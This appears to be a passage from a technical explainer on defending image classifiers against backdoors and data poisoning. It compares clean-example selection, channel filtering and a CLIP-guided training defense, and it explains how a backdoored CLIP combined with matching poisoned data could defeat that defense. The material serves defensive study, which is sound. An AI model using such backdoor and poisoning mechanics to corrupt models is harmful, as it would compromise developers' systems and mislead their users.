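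Selecting clean examples has an advantage over detecting poisoned ones because it can reject many good images along with the poisoned ones and still leave enough to train a head, provided that the encoder's features suit the task. A detector that removes poison has to find almost all of it, and none of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested did.

Accepting poisoned images as clean is dangerous because each round builds on the last, so a few that enter the trusted group early can make others look clean. Gao and colleagues' defense failed abruptly when one more poisoned image entered its starting set. Strict selection lowers this risk but tends to exclude unusual clean images, so accuracy may fall most on rare or varied classes.

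Filtering channels also means the developer no longer uses the encoder exactly as released. Filtering can help when the backdoor relies on channels that respond mainly to the trigger. If the same channels also respond to ordinary objects, removing them reduces clean accuracy, while keeping them preserves part of the backdoor. Attacks such as DRUPE are probably harder to filter because they make triggered features resemble ordinary ones.

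### Using CLIP only during training

A public encoder can also help a developer who does not build the classifier on it. The CLIP-guided defense by Xu and colleagues uses CLIP to sort a suspect dataset into examples that are probably clean and examples that are probably poisoned. CLIP can recognize a stop sign from the class names alone, without learning from the suspect labels, so its prediction can disagree with the label when a photograph of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". The developer then retrains a separate network, using CLIP's class scores as guidance.

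Xu and colleagues tested the defense on four datasets with 11 attacks. It reduced attack success to below 1 percent, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Attack success also stayed low when they replaced CLIP with a weaker version or a backdoored one.

A backdoor in CLIP is less dangerous here than with a linear probe because the finished classifier does not contain CLIP. The backdoor can do harm only by corrupting CLIP's outputs for training images that contain the trigger.

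The backdoor becomes more dangerous if the attacker puts the same trigger in the training data. Suppose CLIP classifies any image with a yellow square as "speed limit", and the dataset contains stop signs with yellow squares labeled "speed limit". CLIP's predictions would then match the false labels, and both its sorting and its guidance would favor the attacker. This is the hardest case for the defense, but the attacker must both get a backdoored CLIP to the developer and poison the dataset with a matching trigger.

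The defense needs CLIP to recognize the classes reasonably well. In the BadEncoder experiments, CLIP classified traffic signs poorly when given only the class names, so the defense would flag many correctly labeled signs as suspicious. On tasks like that, a clean CLIP's errors may be a bigger problem than a backdoor.

The developer also has to train a whole network, which linear probing avoids, but the finished classifier can be much smaller than CLIP and need less compute to run. The developer has to trust CLIP's outputs only on a fixed set of training images, and can check a sample of them by hand, whereas a linear probe requires trusting the encoder on every image that anyone may submit later.
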